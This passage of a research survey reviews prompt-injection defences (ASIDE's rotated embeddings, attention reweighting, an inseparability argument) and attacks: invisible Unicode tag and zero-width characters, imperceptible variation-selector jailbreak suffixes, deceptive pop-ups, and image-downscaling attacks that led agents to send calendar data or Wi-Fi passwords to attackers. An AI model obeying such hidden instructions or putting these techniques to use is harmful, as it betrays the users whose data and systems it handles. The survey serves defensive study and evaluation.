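Hines and colleagues compare marked text to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Callers learned to imitate the tones and make free calls, and telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel.

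Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, attach the label to the token vectors, where an attacker who can only write text cannot forge it. A token in an instruction keeps its usual vector e. The same token in untrusted data enters the network as Re, where R rotates each pair of numbers by 90 degrees:

R(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

Suppose the token "delete" has the two-dimensional vector (3, 1). In the user's request it keeps this vector, but in an email a rotation changes it to (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles because their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation also preserves the angles between the vectors of the email's tokens.

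A rotated vector can still coincide with another token's ordinary vector. For example, a token at (1, −3) would become (3, 1) in an email, the same vector that "delete" has in an instruction. Such close matches should be rare in the thousands of dimensions that real models use, but the rotation does not rule them out.

The model also has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 examples, none of them attacks, rotating the data portions. The comparison models had the same training but used special tokens and a written explanation to separate instructions from data.

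The separation test adds an unrelated instruction to either the main instruction or the data. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it is in the main instruction and ignores it when it is in the data. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points. On Qwen3 8B, the score rose from 45.3 to 71.4, and 90 degrees worked better than any other angle tested.

The next table shows the success of injected instructions, in percent, on two fixed sets of attacks.

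| Model | BIPIA text, markers | BIPIA text, rotation | StruQ, markers | StruQ, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 4.8 | 45.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 4.1 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 | 14.5 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 | 2.8 | 45.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Rotation lowered attack success for every model on BIPIA's text tasks. On the code tasks, which the table leaves out, it lowered attack success for every model except Llama 2 13B, where the rate rose from 14.8% to 17.3%. On this version of StruQ, which places injections before and after the data, nearly all the average improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral, and Qwen3's baseline varied widely between runs.

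A further experiment links the rotation to the model's resistance to injection. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words their ordinary vectors and left everything else rotated, the model followed the injection almost twice as often.

### Later tests of ASIDE

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Heads of Security* that their own defence is more robust to adaptive attacks than ASIDE. They also found that ASIDE can make a model less capable. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test from 68.3% to 52.1% when the prompt contained five worked examples, though it barely changed accuracy when there were none. ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks because it struggled to produce usable tool calls. A low attack success rate in such a test would be weak evidence of security, because a model that cannot call tools also cannot carry out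 attacks that require them.

Shilov and colleagues suspect that the narrow fine-tuning data caused these losses. If so, broader training might avoid them without abandoning the rotation.

Their own defence applies the source label inside the network's attention mechanism. Each attention head computes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text. The defence multiplies the weights on untrusted tokens by a number learned for that head, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. If a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected instruction, a multiplier of 0.1 reduces the injection's share from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can still process the document normally.

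An automated attacker's strongest attacks succeeded 97% of the time on undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% with a fine-tuning defence called SecAlign, and 10% with the attention defence. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time even without a defence.

The 10% may understate the remaining risk. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, while one trained against the attention defence itself reached only 3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that this second attacker received too little feedback to learn well. Attackers with access to the model's weights also reached 50% success against the attention defence, though they needed roughly three times as much compute as against the other two versions.

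### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect prevention is impossible inside a standard language model. They consider control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Their security property requires these decisions to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone has encoded it. If u and u′ have the same meaning, then for any trusted instructions s,

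control(s, u) = control(s, u′).

The argument begins with shared embeddings. A token has the same initial vector whether it comes from the operator or an attacker, so the vector alone cannot reliably identify the source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. The token frequencies that Pant and colleagues measured with Llama 3.1's tokenizer imply a TV of about 0.48, so the best guess from a single token would be wrong about 26% of the time. Single bytes would probably reveal even less, because the same letters are common in both kinds of text.

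Attention carries untrusted text into the computation that produces the control decision. A useful model cannot block this path entirely, because it has to read a document to summarise it.

Finally, training covers only finitely many of the practically unlimited ways to express the same request. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

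### What the argument establishes

The shared-embedding result holds for isolated tokens, but a network also uses position and context. Pant and colleagues assume that the internal vectors for trusted and untrusted text still overlap after the network has processed this context. They support this by measuring a distance between the two groups in Llama 3.1 8B, but a modest distance does not prove overlap, because two groups can be close together without sharing any points.

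The proof's training step shows that examples alone provide no guarantee, but not that a failure must exist. A model that refuses everything satisfies the property exactly, even with shared embeddings and attention. This useless model is a counterexample unless the proof adds a condition that excludes it.

A model can also have this property without resisting injection. If it obeyed an injected instruction in every possible wording, it would still have the property, because its decisions would depend only on meaning. The theorem applies better to adversarial suffixes and disguised spellings than to an injected instruction written as an ordinary sentence in an email.

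In Pant and colleagues' test, two models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques. The injected text changed the length and wording of the answers but not the decision to refuse. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their property.

They class ASIDE as an architecture that escapes the theorem, but it escapes only the shared-embedding step, by giving the same token different vectors in instructions and data. The other two steps still apply because attention mixes the two kinds of text and the model learns from finitely many examples to ignore instructions in data. Some injections succeeded against ASIDE, which confirms that a reliable label does not enforce separation. An external program that decides which tools the model may use, without relying on the model's internal vectors, would provide stronger separation.

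Even a flawless proof that perfect prevention is impossible would be little help in estimating how often attacks succeed. Suppose each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of working. An attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the chance per email is one in a million, that falls to 0.03%. The difference matters greatly to users, and Pant and colleagues themselves say that imperfect defences remain valuable.

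### Injection through screenshots

Web agents face a similar problem with images. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested agents built on Qwen3-VL 8B with pop-ups that looked like ordinary website notices but had buttons leading to harmful destinations. Unlike hidden instructions, the pop-ups were visible to people. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the harmful action before a defence stopped it.

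The table gives success rates in percent. The defended rates are averages over ten defences for agents that receive only screenshots and over eleven for agents that also receive a list of page elements.

| Agent receives | No defence, fixed attack | Defended, fixed attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 92.0 | 78.2 | 91.9 |
| Screenshots and page elements | 89.3 | 81.4 | 92.0 |

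Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so the high average success rates of the adaptive attacks are not mainly due to adaptation. Adapting the attacks made a large difference to only a few defences. Against one screenshot detector, it raised the success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% on one kind of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other.

A source label would be harder to use here than in an email program, because almost everything in a screenshot comes from the website and the agent has to act on some of it. A request to sign in, for example, may be legitimate. The screenshot also didn't show the button's destination, so no image encoder could have passed it to the network.

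Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages, which reduced attack success to zero. But its false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents and to 76.7% for the others. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make an agent much less useful on ordinary websites.

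## Inputs that a person and a model read differently

Some attacks, unlike the pop-ups that misled web agents, depend on a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF. The PDF's text layer, which software extracts, contained a problem that did not appear on the printed page. Both assistants solved the hidden problem along with the others.

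Let φ be the model's encoder, as before, and let ψ stand for everything that turns a file into what a person sees, including the fonts, the colours and the screen. An attacker can hide content from the person whenever two files x and x′ satisfy

ψ(x′) = ψ(x) but φ(x′) ≠ φ(x).

Two inputs can look identical to a person even though the model encodes them differently, and the person can't find the difference by looking more closely at the page. In the reverse case, the model's encoding φ stays the same while the person's encoding ψ changes, so the person sees content that is hidden from the model. In both cases, the vulnerability comes from the difference between the two encoders.

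### Characters that display nothing

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no shape of their own. Its Tags block duplicates the printable ASCII characters (Microsoft, 2026), and most fonts draw nothing for the duplicates. Variation selectors set which version of the preceding character appears, such as a plain or a coloured heart, and have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. Zero-width characters control where lines may break and whether neighbouring letters join.

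Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, count four zero-width characters that can go between English letters without changing how the text looks. A sentence of 60 characters has 59 gaps, so if each gap holds at most one of them, 5⁵⁹ (about 10⁴¹) different strings look like the same sentence.

### Instructions in invisible text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether commercial models follow such text. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer. The instruction was encoded either in tag characters or in eight-bit binary, with one zero-width character standing for 0 and another for 1. In three conditions, the system prompt either gave no hint, named the characters involved, or explained the full decoding rule. In a fourth, it explained the rule and the hidden text also told the model to ignore earlier instructions.

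The table shows how often (in percent) models gave only the hidden answer, averaged over both encodings and all four conditions. The tool let the model write and run Python code.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 |

Models with the tool could decode the characters with a short program. But the averages depend heavily on the hints. When models got no hint, compliance was at most 1.1% without the tool and 11% with it. Someone who controls only a document can't add a hint to the system prompt, and a visible hint in the document would alert readers to the hidden text. The high rates therefore mostly measure whether a model can decode hidden text when told how.

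When given hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. A filter that deletes tag characters before they reach OpenAI's models would explain the result equally well.

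Some newer models follow hidden instructions without a hint. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the instruction tells the model to add a telltale line to its answer. In August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash added the line in all 18 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and Claude Opus 5 warned the user about the hidden characters instead of acting on them.

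The two studies also measured different things. Graves's instruction contradicted the visible question, and an answer that included both the hidden and the correct word did not count as compliance. The teachers' instruction only added a line to an otherwise normal answer, so a model could obey it and still do what the student asked. Even when the visible prompt prohibited extra lines, Grok added the line in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six.

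Aiersilan and colleagues also report that Llama 3 never followed the hidden instruction, and conclude that its tokenizer drops tag characters. This is doubtful, because Llama 3 uses byte-level BPE, which can encode any string. The hosting service may have removed the characters, or the model may have received and ignored them.

### Suffixes that nobody can see

Hidden characters don't have to spell anything to work as an attack. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) appended 800 to 1,200 variation selectors to harmful requests. They changed the selectors at random and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The result is an adversarial suffix like those GCG finds, but with no visible text.

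On 50 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on four open models. Unmodified requests succeeded 0% to 12% of the time and requests with random selectors 0% to 28%, so most of the effect came from the search. All four models (Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and an early Mistral) are old.

Such a suffix gives the attacker plenty of control. There are 256 selectors, so each one carries 8 bits. A suffix of 800 carries 6,400 bits, about 19 times as many as a suffix of twenty ordinary tokens. But software can easily spot the suffix because it adds roughly 3,000 tokens to a short request.

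Invisibility matters less in a jailbreak than in prompt injection. The person who types a jailbreak already knows what it contains, so hiding the suffix deceives only someone who reviews the prompts. Gao and colleagues also tested prompt injection, and the models carried out the injected task every time. In their example, however, the injected instruction is visible and only the suffix is hidden, so a careful reader could still have noticed the attack.

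### Which encoders pass the characters on

*Out of Sight* (2026) points out that subword tokenizers, byte-level tokenizers and those that fall back on bytes for rare characters can all turn invisible characters into tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer turns 93.75% of the variation selectors into four tokens each. UTF-8 stores exactly the same share in four bytes, which suggests that the tokenizer makes one token from each byte. A byte-level model would receive the same bytes, so switching from subwords to bytes gives no protection against these characters.

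If a model reads text as a rendered image, and the renderer draws nothing for a character and leaves no space for it, the image is the same with or without that character. Rendering then blocks both instructions and suffixes written in such characters. If the renderer instead draws an empty box for unknown characters, both the model and a person viewing the same image can see the box. An operator who renders text to block these attacks still has to check for new weaknesses, because Song and colleagues found that some models refuse fewer harmful requests when the text is an image.

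Reading the picture also helps when the stored text is harmless but the displayed text is not. LayerX, a security company, made a web page whose stored text was fan fiction about a video game. A custom font drew different letters, so visitors saw instructions that would have given an attacker control of their computer. In December 2025 the company asked 11 AI assistants whether the page was safe, and all said it posed no security concern.

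| Reader | Invisible characters | White text on a white page | Font that draws other letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person looking at the screen | sees nothing | sees nothing | reads the drawn text |
| Subword or byte model given the stored text | receives them | receives it | reads the stored text |
| Model given a picture of the page | receives nothing | receives nothing, if the colours match exactly | reads the drawn text |

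### Normalizing and deleting characters

Operators who want to keep a text encoder can clean the text first. Unicode defines several normalization forms, which convert equivalent strings to a single version. NFC, for example, gives "é" the same code whether someone typed it as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. NFKC also replaces variants such as "①" with "1". The Unicode Consortium recommends forms like NFC for comparing equivalent strings and forms like NFKC for looser matching, but neither kind was designed to remove invisible characters. Nemecek and colleagues list NFC as removing almost nothing and NFKC as removing only the variants. EmojiFYI's *Unicode Normalization Forms* notes that variation selectors survive every form.

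The operator therefore has to delete these characters outright, and that has costs, because each kind has legitimate uses.

| Step | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| NFKC | stylistic variants, such as full-width letters | distinctions such as "①" and "1" |
| Delete tag characters | hidden text in tag characters | the flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
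| Delete variation selectors | suffixes made of selectors | the choice between plain and coloured symbols, and some variants of Chinese characters |
| Delete zero-width characters | hidden text in zeros and ones | correct joining of letters in Arabic and many South Asian scripts, and some combined emoji |
| Unicode's full fold for lookalikes | invisible characters and listed lookalikes | distinctions such as the digit 1 and the letter l |

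Deleting tag characters does little damage to legitimate text, but it does affect the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Each consists of a black flag followed by tag characters that name the country, so deletion turns all three into the same black flag. These emoji also caused false alarms in Microsoft's first detector for hidden text, which Microsoft fixed by adding an exception for the three sequences.

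Zero-width characters are harder to handle because deleting them all, which loses little in English, damages ordinary text in Persian or Hindi, where they affect how letters join. Graves recommends filtering the particular patterns that hidden messages use. This preserves normal writing, but an attacker who knows the patterns can look for another. Allowing joiners only where a script needs them would be stricter, but the operator would have to maintain the rule for every script.

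### Images that change when they shrink

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model, which creates a similar gap. Suppose a system reduces a photograph from 3,584 by 3,584 pixels to 896 by 896 by keeping one pixel from each four-by-four block. The model's input then depends on only a sixteenth of the pixels, while a person looking at the original sees mostly the rest. An attacker can change the pixels the system keeps so that a message appears only in the small version.

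Real systems usually blend several pixels instead of keeping one. A common method, bicubic interpolation, computes each new pixel from sixteen old ones but gives some of them more weight, so the attacker concentrates on those. In Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), researchers sent test patterns to each product to identify its method, then built images to match. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In Google's command-line tool, an innocent-looking picture caused the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool was using a default setting that approved such actions without asking.

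Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads or showing users the image that the model will receive, rather than relying on a supposedly safer way to shrink images. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an input should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it.

Text in an image can also escape notice because nobody looks at the image. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which an agent opened an image with text laid over it, followed the instructions in the text and sent saved Wi-Fi passwords to an attacker. The paper reports high success rates for attacks on agents in general, but those rates combine many attack routes and don't show how often text in images works.

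### Demonstrations and real attacks

The studies by Graves and by Gao and colleagues are laboratory tests, but security researchers have also demonstrated hidden text on real products. These demonstrations began soon after the discovery in January 2024 that models can follow instructions in tag characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* credits that discovery to Riley Goodside. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack on Microsoft's assistant in which the model wrote invisible text into a link.

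Lists of affected products go out of date quickly and sometimes conflict. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the security company FireTail found that hidden tag text worked on Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. But Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude models up to version 4 as following it every time. Google told FireTail that the problem could lead only to social engineering and was not a security bug. A related trick that hides text behind an emoji worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on DeepSeek (FireTail, 2026).

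Attackers have used invisible characters on a large scale outside the laboratory, though the best-documented campaign targeted email filters rather than AI assistants. The senders put an invisible "tag character" inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them. Microsoft's detector flagged about 21,000 emails containing tag characters on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, and the campaign later peaked at 2.37 million a day. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the messages it sampled. Its other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation, caught over 99% of the emails without relying on the tag characters.

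People have also begun hiding instructions for AI models in real documents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a court document with a hidden instruction telling any AI model to side with the document's author. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) probably refers to the same filing in its example of white text on a white page, an old trick for misleading search engines. These cases don't show how often the technique works.

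### One form for every reader

In the phishing campaign, a person and a filter read the same email. Adding an AI assistant that also reads it makes three pairs of readers that can disagree. In general, k readers with different encoders form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so each new encoder adds a possible disagreement with every existing reader. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) makes the same point about software that asks a person to approve a tool's description, since nothing ensures that the displayed text matches what the model receives.

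An operator can remove these disagreements by converting the input once, to a form c(x), and giving every reader only c(x). If c discards the invisible characters, no reader receives them. The conversion can start from what the person sees. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of an email and extract the visible text, and an operator could pass that text to the assistant too. This would have removed Howard's extra problem and revealed the drawn text on LayerX's page, but it would also lose useful information that isn't visible, such as the address behind a link. The conversion can also start from what the model receives, as when a product shows the user the shrunken image. This loses nothing the model needs, but it works only if the user checks the image.

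Conversion to a shared form has to be the last conversion before the person and the model read the input. If a system produces one picture for both but then shrinks it for the model alone, they again receive different inputs. Even when both receive the same picture, they can perceive it differently, since pixel changes too small for a person to notice can still fool a model.
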